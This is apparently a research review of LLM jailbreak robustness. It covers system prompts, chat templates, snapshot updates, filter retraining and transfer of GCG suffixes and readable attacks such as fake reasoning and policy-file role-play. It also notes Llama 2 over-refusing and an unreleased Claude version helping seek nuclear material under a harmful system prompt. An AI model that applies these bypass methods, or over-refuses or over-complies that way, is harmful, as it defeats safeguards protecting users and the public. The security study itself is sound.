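Llama 2's original default system prompt told the model to be helpful but avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. According to a notice reproduced in *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024), the model's developers later recommended removing the prompt as the default because it caused too many false refusals. Researchers who tested "Llama 2" might therefore have tested it with or without this prompt.

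According to *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), Chao and colleagues used the default system prompt when they tested PAIR, but the original TAP experiments did not. Comparing the two papers' Llama 2 results would therefore mix the effect of the attack with that of the system prompt. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) avoids this problem by testing Llama-2-7B-Chat both with the old prompt and with none. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) reports that the choice of system prompt affects results for both attacks and defences, so it uses the prompts from an earlier study.

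*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a more revealing comparison, although its attack was white-box. The researchers edited the weights of several open models to suppress refusals, then tested the edited models with different system prompts. Llama 2's default prompt made the attack much less successful on Llama 2 models. Qwen's default prompt had little effect on Qwen models, possibly because it contained no safety rules. But the attack still had a high success rate when the researchers gave the edited Qwen models the Llama 2 prompt. The same safety instructions can therefore protect one model much more than another.

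### Chat templates and restyled text

The chat template is also part of the context. A suffix comes just before the markers that end the user's message and open the assistant's reply, so a search over its tokens may tune the suffix to those markers. If the developer changes the template, different tokens follow the suffix, and it may stop working. Readable attacks should depend less on the exact markers, unless they try to imitate them. Replaying the same jailbreaks under two templates would test this directly.

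In related tests of what happens inside the model, Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text affected which role the model assigned to it more than the tags did. They took a conversation about gardening that included a model's private reasoning, and used their role probes to measure how strongly the model represented that passage as reasoning. The average was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when tags marked the whole conversation as the user's. In tests on four open models, text written in the style of a user still registered as 76% to 88% "user" when the researchers put it in tool tags.

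The same paper is the source of a widely repeated figure, that restyling text cut an attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The blogger Simon Willison quoted it in June 2026 from the researchers' online summary. A language model wrote a false justification for each of 313 harmful requests, in the style of the target model's private reasoning. The researchers tested six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, by sending each request and its justification together in one message, with no revision. The success rate fell when another model rephrased each justification, keeping its argument but removing the features typical of the target's reasoning.

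The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Style had a large effect, and the probe results suggest why. The original justifications registered as 79% "reasoning", more than the model's real reasoning did, while the rephrased ones registered as 29%.

This experiment changed the attack but not its context, so the 61% and 10% figures don't measure the effect of a new system prompt or template. They show that an attack can lose most of its effectiveness when its wording changes, even if its argument stays the same. A template change that altered how a model's own reasoning normally looks might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

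In a study of prompt injection, researchers tested changes in formatting by hiding one fixed command in web pages, using 212 wrappers that varied the separators, headings and claims about who was speaking. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented it least like user text and 70% when it represented it most like user text. The researchers wrote the wrappers in advance and didn't revise them after failures, so differences in search effort can't explain the gap.

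Tags may still matter despite these results. *When Context Gets Root* argues that training makes a model give more influence to text that software has labelled as privileged. This is compatible with the results if models use both labels and style but tend to follow style when the two conflict.

### SPLX's figures for GPT-5

The day after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the security company SPLX claimed that the model failed 89% of its tests with no system prompt and 43% with what it called OpenAI's basic prompt layer. These figures come from the overall scores in SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), which were 11 and 57 out of 100. Information Security Buzz reported the percentages as the share of attacks that succeeded, but the scores also cover hallucinations and compliance with business rules, such as refusing off-topic tasks, which a model can't identify without a system prompt.

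SPLX's separate score for security, which covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, rose from 2 to 43 with the basic prompt. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios under each configuration but didn't say whether the attacks adapted to the model's replies.

The company also tested a "hardened" system prompt produced by its own software. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* reports a 45% failure rate with this prompt, slightly worse than with the basic one, but a higher security score of 55. SPLX sells prompt hardening and other protections, and it published too little about its attacks and scoring for others to check the results. The figures are best treated as a vendor's claim that GPT-5 depended heavily on its system prompt.

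### When a system prompt makes attacks easier

A new system prompt can also help an attacker. In SPLX's tests, the basic prompt lowered GPT-4o's security score from 82 to 52, although it raised the overall score from 29 to 81.

A clearer case comes from the GPTFuzzer experiment, where 97% of the jailbreaks found for Llama-2-13B-Chat under the long message also worked with the short message, but only 68% worked with no message. The paper's discussion attributes these figures to a different set of jailbreaks, but its table clearly assigns them to this one. The base version, without chat training, showed a similar gap, at 66% and 48%. The description of a helpful assistant may have made the models more willing to comply, or the jailbreaks may have worked better with a system message because the search found them with one present. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

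A system prompt that encourages helpfulness might lower every refusal score by 0.5. An attacker might discard a prompt that failed in one product with a score of +0.3, but the same prompt would score −0.2 and work in a product with this system prompt. Operators therefore can't assume that an attack is harmless because it failed on a different product built on the same model.

The risk is greater when the attacker can write the system prompt, as programmers with direct access to a model often can. Training a model to rank system instructions first gives more authority to whoever writes them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, according to Willison's notes on it, has a section on excessive compliance with harmful system prompts, with transcripts in which an earlier, unreleased version of the model tried to help find weapons-grade nuclear material on a simulated dark web.

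## What happens to an attack when the model is updated?

An attack that worked last month may fail today because the developer has changed the model, a filter in front of it or the interface people use to reach it. These changes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Some stop old prompts from working but barely slow down an attacker who searches for new ones, while others slow the search but leave old prompts working.

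### What can change behind the same name

Developers often offer a model under a general name that points to one of several dated snapshots. Until February 16, 2024, programmers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" from OpenAI got a snapshot from June 2023, and after that they got one from January 2024. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tells users about model updates by email but makes some without notice.

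A new snapshot has new weights, so the probability of every token can shift, even if the developer wasn't trying to make the model safer. Suffixes optimised against the old probabilities are the most likely to break, especially if the search stopped at its first success. Readable instructions depend less on exact probabilities, but developers can more easily recognise them and train against them.

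Developers can also collect known jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This mainly affects those prompts and similar ones, though more general safety training can help too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on about 20,000 examples from a public safety dataset. The model then refused more often under all three automated attacks they tried, but it became worse at three ordinary language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

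Retraining a filter doesn't change the model. The filter blocks certain prompts before the model answers them, so the same prompts could still work in another product that uses the model without the filter. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that its trained refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks, whereas a developer can retrain a separate filter far more often.

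The provider can also remove a feature of the interface. If it stops returning output probabilities, attackers can no longer use them to guide a random search, but suffixes they have already found may work as well as before.

Some interfaces let a programmer write the first words of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. This is called prefilling, and it gives an attacker a more direct way to make the reply start by agreeing to the request. If a provider withdraws prefilling, attacks that depend on it stop working immediately. The attacker can still ask for the same opening in an ordinary message, but the model can decline. Providers can't withdraw prefilling from an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used prefilling to make Llama 3.1 write practice jailbreaks for training a filter.

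### Old prompts and new searches

Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests, and a search finds a working prompt for 80 of them on the old version of a model. The developer then releases a new version. The attacker resends the 80 prompts unchanged, and 12 still work. When the attacker runs the whole search again on the new version, with the same budget, it finds working prompts for 70 of the 100 requests. These invented results give two different measures of the update:

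share of old prompts that still work = 12 / 80 = 15%

success of the search relative to before = 70 / 80 = 87.5%

Most of the old strings no longer work, but the method that found them is almost as effective as before. A developer who only replayed the old strings could truthfully announce that the update blocks 85% of known jailbreaks, even though an attacker who searched again could still get answers to 70 requests, down from 80.

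Removing a feature can have the opposite effect. The last column of this table, also invented, shows what might happen if the provider kept the old weights but stopped returning the output probabilities that the search used.

| | Before any change | New weights | Output probabilities withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompts that work when resent | 80 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Requests answered after a fresh search | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

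Here a replay test would suggest that the provider had achieved almost nothing, although finding new jailbreaks had become much harder.

Both measures can mislead. As with changed system prompts, some of the 80 prompts might fail by chance even on the old version. If only 60 worked when resent there, the fairer figure for the new weights would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. The success rate of a fresh search can also hide an increase in the number of queries needed. A successful search might take 20 queries on average before the update and 60 after it, even though the success rate has hardly changed.

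For a given attack and pair of model versions, published studies of updates rarely report both what happened to old prompts and how well the method performed. Most report only one, and some don't describe the experiment clearly enough to tell which.

### How long people share a prompt, and how long it works

Shen and colleagues reported lifetimes for community jailbreaks, such as over 240 days for one of the most successful prompts. These lifetimes measure how long people went on sharing a prompt, which may have stopped working before then or gone on working afterwards.

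Their test of the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 is better evidence of how long a prompt keeps working, because it reused old prompts. Most of them failed, but rewording them recovered part of the loss, so the ideas lasted better than the exact wording. The researchers didn't run a new search on the updated model.

Researchers have to keep sending a prompt to find out when it stops working. Chu and colleagues tested 12 black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January 19 to August 30, 2024. This period happened to include the day the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" was switched to a newer snapshot.

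On GPT-3.5, the success rates of all the attacks except PAIR declined around the time of the update. The update largely stopped the human-written prompts and most of the attacks that disguise the request, such as by encoding it. GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP stayed relatively stable throughout.

GPT-4 is a useful comparison because its name pointed to the same June 2023 snapshot for the whole period. Its results changed little, with only minor declines for Base64 and one of the human-written prompts. Old attacks could also still work on an old snapshot. In the researchers' main comparison, GPT-4 answered 62% of the questions when prompted with the AIM persona, which people were already sharing in early 2023.

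These results suggest that attacks on a hosted model tend to weaken abruptly when the version changes, rather than gradually over time, but the evidence comes from one switch on one model. After the switch, success rates on GPT-3.5 still shifted slightly, although the model name still referred to the same snapshot. Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept making small changes, but random variation in the model's replies or the judge's verdicts could produce similar shifts.

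The text of the human-written prompts never changes, so testing them again clearly meant replaying them. The researchers describe testing the automated attacks every two weeks, but they don't specify whether they ran each search again or sent the old prompts again. Running new searches would have been feasible, since on GPT-3.5 GPTFuzzer needed about two hours to get through all 160 questions and TAP about eight. If the researchers did that, the results look much like the invented example, in which the handwritten prompts failed and the search methods kept working. If they sent old prompts again, the results would mean that prompts found by search outlasted the handwritten ones, which is more surprising.

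### Newer versions aren't always more resistant

Liu and colleagues compared more versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, plus three generations of Meta's open Llama models and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. They attacked the models with GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP, ran each test three times, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The table shows results for some of these models.

| Model | Most resistant version under attack | How the newest version tested compared |
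|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | January 2024 version was weaker |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | April 2024 version was weaker, and the weakest of all against GPTFuzzer |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | This was the newest version |
| Llama chat models, smallest size | Depended on the attack | Llama 3 was weaker than Llama 2 against GPTFuzzer but stronger against PAIR and TAP |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | The newest | This was the newest version |
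| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | An earlier version | Newest version refused most before optimisation but was weaker under attack |

The GPT-3.5 results fit those from Shen and colleagues' replay on the November 2023 version, and suggest that the next version was less resistant. The November version was also much worse at ordinary tasks. On one test that involved classifying sentences as positive or negative, it got 19% right, compared with 87% for the previous version and 74% for the next. Its answers often didn't follow the required format. Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have caused some of this, but they couldn't see inside the model to check.

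The choice of measure can change which version looks better. If *C* is the share of requests a model refuses before an attack optimises the prompt, and *R* is the share it refuses afterwards, the researchers define the performance drop as

(*C* − *R*) / *C*

Suppose an old version refuses 70% of requests before optimisation and 55% after it, a performance drop of 15/70, or 21%. A new version refuses 98% before and 70% after, a drop of 28/98, or 29%. The new version is worse by this measure, yet it refuses more requests under attack. Among the smaller Qwen models, the newest version likewise had the largest drop but the lowest attack success rates. *R* is therefore more useful for deciding whether to upgrade.

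The paper concludes that updates don't consistently make models more robust, partly because newer models often did badly on tests of classification errors and factual mistakes. The jailbreak results alone are more mixed, and GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen models clearly improved.

Some of the results also need caution. Liu and colleagues found that all the Llama models refused almost every request before the attacks, but Chu and colleagues, who created the set of questions, found that Llama 2 answered 31% of them and Llama 3 answered 39% without any jailbreak. The two papers may have measured different things, since Liu and colleagues aren't clear about what their unoptimised prompts contained. They are also inconsistent about which of the largest Llama models was most resistant to GPTFuzzer, naming both the oldest version and a newer one.

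It is also unclear whether this was a replay or a fresh search. In their overview of the experiment, the researchers describe generating attack prompts with other models and then sending them to each version, which would be a replay. Elsewhere, they describe the attacks as refining each prompt using the target's replies, which would be a fresh search. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week to catch unannounced updates, but those tests measured only classification errors, not jailbreaks.

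### Eleven attacks on twelve models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent improvement. They applied 11 methods, including DAN, PAIR and Crescendo, to 60 harmful questions and sent the resulting 660 attacks to four Llama models and eight GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on models released later, most clearly within a single family.

Methods that needed a model to work on used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, both already old by 2026, to make their attack prompts. The experiment is therefore closer to a replay test. It shows that attacks prepared on these older models do worse on newer ones, but not how well the same methods would do if an attacker ran them on the newer models directly. Some of the decline may reflect differences between the target models and the two used to produce the attacks.

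The researchers also found that attacks sometimes failed on small models because the models couldn't follow complicated instructions, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to understand Base64. An update that makes a model more capable could therefore make some old attacks more successful.

Their judge was stricter than most, requiring a reply to answer the original question completely. They built two versions, and the smaller one, which scored the 12 models, agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult replies. On the same replies, the judging method of Chu and colleagues was right only 29% of the time, mostly because it accepted replies that didn't provide what the question asked for. The test was harsh on that method because it left out obvious refusals, required complete answers and used a smaller judging model than the one Chu and colleagues had validated.

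The disagreement matters for longitudinal studies because Liu and colleagues used the same judging instructions, though with GPT-4 as the judge. If a newer model replies politely without giving useful help, a lenient judge may still count the attack as a success.

### How developers patch from a few examples

Developers can respond to a new jailbreak without first collecting thousands of them. Peng and colleagues tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole jailbreak method from a handful of examples. They used six methods, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers, against GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by a filter on the user's input.

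The researchers started with as few as one successful example of each method. In a step they call proliferation, a language model summarised how the example worked and wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, producing 1,000 attempts per method. They then trained the filter on these attempts and on harmless prompts from real conversations, and adjusted its threshold so that it wouldn't simply block more of everything.

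Given one example of each method, the retrained filter reduced the success rate of new prompts made by the same methods by 99.6%. With that reduction, an attack that originally succeeded 50% of the time would succeed about once in 500 attempts. The filter also reduced the success rate of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. For example, it learned from one kind of code and was then tested on Morse code.

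How well a filter handles variants also depends on how it learns. The researchers had a language model write search patterns that matched features of the known attacks. These patterns worked well on new prompts made by the same methods but much less well on the variants. Rewording a prompt easily evades a pattern that matches particular wording, but a trained filter can pick up more general features.

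All the approaches led to more refusals of harmless prompts, but the increase was minimal for the retrained filter. This may be partly because the filter was trained on harmless prompts from the same collection used to test it.

These tests fall between replaying old attacks and searching for new ones. The test prompts were new, so the filter couldn't succeed just by remembering old ones. But the researchers prepared them as fixed sets, with variants standing in for attackers' attempts to adapt. The results therefore show that developers can quickly block prompts similar to those they have seen, but not how much harder the update makes it to find a new prompt that works.

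Patching also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful replies after sending them to the user, for example through slower checks or human review. If a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, even a fast patch comes too late.

### Filters fall behind as attacks change

A filter that nobody updates misses more attacks over time. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

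The data only partly represents real traffic. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot, but providers keep records of actual attacks private, so the researchers had to estimate which jailbreaks people were using. They took 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for jailbreaks that worked, and drew ten samples for each day. On average, they weighted half of the draws by a prompt's votes, to represent novices who pick something popular, and the other half by how quickly it was gaining votes, to represent experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 of the jailbreaks. The other 900 came mainly from the forum posts and prompt-sharing sites that Shen and colleagues had searched, after careful relabelling. The researchers themselves added the harmful questions to nearly all of the prompts.

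The researchers then retrained the filter every week on new prompts that the previous version had labelled as harmful or harmless, treating those labels as correct. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, the unchanged filter missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

This works only if attacks change slowly. As long as most new jailbreaks resemble the old ones, the filter labels them correctly and learns their new features before the next change. The study may make this look easier than it is, because more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or try to avoid it. The filter also did worse when it started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, missing 2.7% of jailbreaks even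 at a setting that allowed three times as many false alarms.

The retrained filter did badly on unfamiliar attacks, catching only 14% of successful GCG attacks and 10% of those made by AutoDAN, the genetic search. To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that classifies prompts by the replies they get, regardless of their wording. When a prompt gets a harmful reply, the system replaces the harmful question with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the replies cover at least five kinds, the system treats the rest of the prompt as a general jailbreak. This caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks. The second system missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained filter did, so it would be more useful for finding new training examples than for replacing the filter.

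These figures measure how often a filter recognises a jailbreak, not how often the model behind it gives a harmful reply. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained filter missed, 43% didn't get a harmful reply from the test model. The experiment also kept the model fixed while the attacks changed, the reverse of a replay test.

### When an update reopens a weakness

An update can also make an old attack work again. The new version may be trained on data that lacks some of the jailbreaks its predecessor learned to refuse. Developers may also relax refusals because users complain that the model rejects harmless questions. Replaying old jailbreaks before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, can catch some of these mistakes, but only for attacks the developer already knows about.

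The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that newer versions can be less resistant to attack than older ones. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 fixed a weakness in biology that Grok 4.3 had but was no safer in other areas. The security company Adversa AI reports in *We broke GPT-5.4 safety with 10 examples and 2 words* (2026) that its own attack technique worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5, and warns that upgrading may have introduced a vulnerability.

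| Model | Requests on which the attack worked at least once |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 each |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 5 |

If the figures are right, the weakness existed before GPT-5, disappeared, came back in GPT-5.1, disappeared again in GPT-5.2 and returned in GPT-5.4. The more expensive "pro" versions that the company tested, including GPT-5.4 Pro, resisted the attack on all five requests.

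The evidence is weak. The advertised 60% success rate for GPT-5.4 means the attack worked on three of five requests, and the company counted a request as a success if any of many attempts worked. On GPT-5.1, which has the same 60% score, only 7.8% of individual attempts succeeded. Five requests are also too few to show that a version is safe. An attack that works on 45% of all requests would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all five in a random sample.

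The results may also be biased towards GPT-5.4, because Adversa AI reports results on that model when it explains which features make the attack effective. If the company refined the attack on GPT-5.4, it tested the other versions with an attack designed for a different model, and a search aimed at GPT-5 might have found a variant that worked.

Adversa AI sells security testing and uses the result to argue that customers should test every update, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its advice is reasonable given the independent results for older models. But the claim that GPT-5.4 is more vulnerable to this attack than GPT-5 needs a larger test, with a new search of equal size on each version.

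## Does an attack built for one model work on another?

To an attacker, an updated model is a different but similar model. It has new weights but may keep the old model's pretraining, tokenizer and chat template. Research on whether attacks transfer between models therefore gives some idea of which attacks might still work after an update. But most of this research compares separately trained models, which usually have less in common than two versions of the same model.

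An attack may transfer to other requests, to other models, or to both. A suffix that works on many requests to one model may have no effect on another model, so a result for one kind of transfer is weak evidence about the other.

### GCG suffixes on other models

The strongest early claims of transfer concern GCG, which uses an open model's gradients to find a suffix. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and reported that they also worked on commercial models, with success rates of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

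These figures may not give the chance that a single suffix transfers. The paper sometimes averages over suffixes and sometimes counts a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes works. If five suffixes each worked on a different 15% of requests, the second method would give a success rate of 75%.

Later tests mostly found less transfer. For example, Chao and colleagues' suffixes rarely worked on GPT-4. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B did much worse on other models.

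Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim of transfer on 13 open models. They used three of the original combinations of source models, all from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, and built three suffixes for each combination. They subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, so a model that already answered harmful requests didn't count as evidence of transfer.

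The suffixes had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B, but some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Most of the resistant models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were generally easier to attack, though OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted the transferred suffixes.

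Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't transfer to Llama-2-13B-Chat, or the other way round, although the same company trained both models in a similar way. This is weak evidence that a suffix would stop working after an update, because GCG rarely found a good suffix for either model. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only four percentage points, so there was little success to transfer. Llama Guard, which judged the responses, often misses real jailbreaks and may also have hidden some transfer.

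Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes can't exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title, and its abstract describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence, but it also reports figures for attack suffixes tested on some newer models. The suffixes were built on undefended models with an attack designed to transfer better than GCG. The closed models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini.

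| Source of the suffixes | Success on that model | Average on four other open models | Average on three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81% | 16% | 2% |

A high success rate on the source model did not reliably predict transfer. The suffixes built for Llama-3-8B, the hardest of the three models to attack, transferred best. This may be because a suffix needs a stronger effect to work on a resistant model, which leaves a wider margin on weaker ones. With only three source models, the pattern could also be due to chance.

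### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for internal differences between suffixes that transfer and those that don't. For each of four small open models, they used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. A language model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

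The study relies on the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. At a chosen layer of the model, the researchers computed

**v** = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

If **a** is the activation for a request by itself and **a′** is the activation once the suffix follows it, the suffix's push away from refusal is

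**a** · **v** − **a′** · **v**

They also measured how strongly each request pointed towards refusal before any suffix was added, and how far the suffix moved the activation in directions unrelated to refusal. Separately, they tested whether a suffix transferred better between requests with similar meanings.

The table converts the study's regression coefficients into changes in the odds of success when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The first three rows come from a joint analysis, with the other factors held at their averages.

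| Factor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix pushes further away from refusal | × 21 | × 32 | × 37 | × 2.9 |
| Request points more strongly towards refusal | × 0.28 | × 0.01 | × 0.25 | No clear effect |
| Suffix causes a larger unrelated shift | × 1.3 | × 0.46 | × 0.76 | × 1.7 |
| The two requests are more similar (separate analysis) | × 1.9 | × 1.1 | × 1.9 | × 1.3 |

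For example, multiplying the odds by 21 raises a suffix's chance of success from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 70% (odds of 21 to 9). The push was the strongest factor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. The three factors in the joint analysis, with their interactions, explained between 19% and 69% of the variation, while similarity between requests explained less than 5%.

The push resembles the refusal score in the earlier illustration of system prompts. A suffix with a large push can still work when a request starts out closer to refusal. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

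But the push is partly a measure of whether the attack worked. The researchers measured it on the target model with the suffix already in place, and a model whose activations have moved away from refusal is naturally less likely to refuse. An attacker with only black-box access can't measure the push, so they can't use it to predict which suffix will still work after an update.

The researchers therefore tested whether a larger push would help. They added a reward for it to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. At the best setting, the average success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but stronger rewards lowered it below 1.4%. The push may help cause transfer, but deliberately increasing it made only a small difference in this test.

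The evidence on transfer between models is more limited because it covers only one pair. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less resistant Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2, in line with the results for Llama-3-8B above. Suffixes that produced a larger push were also more likely to succeed when transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes succeeded to show a clear pattern.

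### Does a longer search make a suffix less general?

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) suggest overfitting as an explanation for a surprising result on Mistral-7B. A search may tune a suffix to details of one request that other requests don't share. If so, stopping early could produce a weaker suffix that works on more requests.

Researchers took 15 GCG suffixes from five models and tried each on 29 requests it wasn't built for. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time on average. A suffix's final loss is low when the source model assigns a high probability to the agreeable opening that the search optimises for. Suffixes with a high loss, which the search had optimised less successfully, worked on 71.3% of requests, compared with 46.3% for the others.

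The difference is based on very few suffixes. The overall average of 51.3% implies that three of the 15 suffixes had a high loss. One of those three worked on 93.1% of the requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. The suffixes also came from different models and requests, so a high loss may reflect a difficult request or a resistant source model rather than a search that stopped too soon.

In a more direct test, the researchers stopped the search on Mistral after different numbers of steps and tried the suffixes on eight new requests.

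| Search steps | Average loss | Success on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
| 200 | 1.38 | 33.8% |
| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

Success on other requests rose slightly with longer searches, whereas it should have fallen if those searches overfitted to the original request. With ten source requests and eight targets, the percentages correspond to 24 successes out of 80 after ten steps and 29 out of 80 after 500. This difference is too small to show that longer searches help, but it doesn't support the overfitting explanation either. The claim in the paper's main text that success varied little with the loss is also hard to reconcile with the gap between 71.3% and 46.3%.

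The results may be due more to Mistral than to GCG. Ten steps of search were enough to reach a 30% success rate, so it would help to know how often Mistral answered the same requests with no suffix or with random tokens. Suffixes worked on less than 1% of requests they weren't built for on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and on 5.3% on Qwen-1.5-14B.

These tests don't rule out the separate possibility that an attack overfits to a particular model or system prompt. Researchers could test this by saving a suffix at several points in one search and replaying each version on later snapshots of the same model.

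### Related models and adapted copies

If attacks transfer because models process harmful requests in similar ways, they should transfer best between the models that are most alike. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this using centred kernel alignment, which takes two models' representations of the same prompts and compares which prompts each model represents as similar to one another. A score of 1 means the two patterns of similarity match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

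Within a model family, more similar pairs of models had more GCG transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer. This doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that shared internal structure governs transfer in general. The result within families is more relevant to updates, since a new version normally belongs to the same family as the old one. It suggests that small updates should break fewer suffixes than large ones, though the researchers didn't test successive versions.

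Du and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between more closely related models, an original and an adapted copy of it. They made the copies with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, about 16 megabytes on average. Suffixes built on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B had a reported success rate of zero on the adapted copies.

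The researchers designed this adaptation to break suffixes, so the result doesn't show that any small update would. They trained it on harmful requests followed by random tokens, to steer a search towards "trap" tokens that rarely led to a harmful answer. Testing a copy adapted only on everyday instructions would have shown how much of the effect came from the defence and how much from changing the weights at all.

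The reported success rate of zero also depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains trap tokens, because the defender could then trace it. When they ran their transfer-oriented attack from scratch on the adapted models, it produced 91 real jailbreaks, but all were traceable and so counted as failures. With 100 requests for each of three models, 91 jailbreaks is a rate of about 30%, compared with 69% before the adaptation. Being able to trace attacks after the fact may be enough for some defenders, but the attackers would still get their answers.

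Some suffixes built on the adapted copies kept a limited effect on the originals, but the paper describes transfer as near zero in both directions.

AnchorRep is also an adaptation designed as a defence. It trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from how a second, fixed model represents them. On Mistral-7B, it stopped almost all attacks transferred from a collection of 20 models, but had mixed effects on attacks that the researchers built directly against the defended version.

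| Attack on Mistral-7B | Original | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred GCG suffixes | 36% | 1% |
| New GCG search | 76% | 40% |
| New AutoDAN search | 76% | 2% |
| New PAIR search | 76% | 66% |
| New TAP search | 58% | 58% |

The transferred suffixes and the new searches used different tests, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the whole prompt in ordinary language, lost little or none of their effectiveness. Testing the adapted model only with old suffixes would have made it look almost immune to attack.

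### Readable attacks and rewritten ideas

A readable prompt is in principle more likely to transfer, because any capable model can understand it. The AIM persona transferred between several developers' models, but not to Llama 3.

The HackAPrompt competition, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff et al., 2023), collected over 600,000 prompts written against three models. Competitors mostly had to make a model abandon its instructions and output a fixed phrase. When the organisers tried successful prompts on other models, some worked but many didn't. The contest tested overriding a model's instructions more than getting harmful help from it, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

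In April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer claimed in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* that a single prompt template worked on models from most major developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The template combined role-play with text written to look like a policy file. Ye and colleagues found that models judge the role of a text largely by its style. This may explain why the template worked, since a model might treat text that looks like configuration as coming from the operator.

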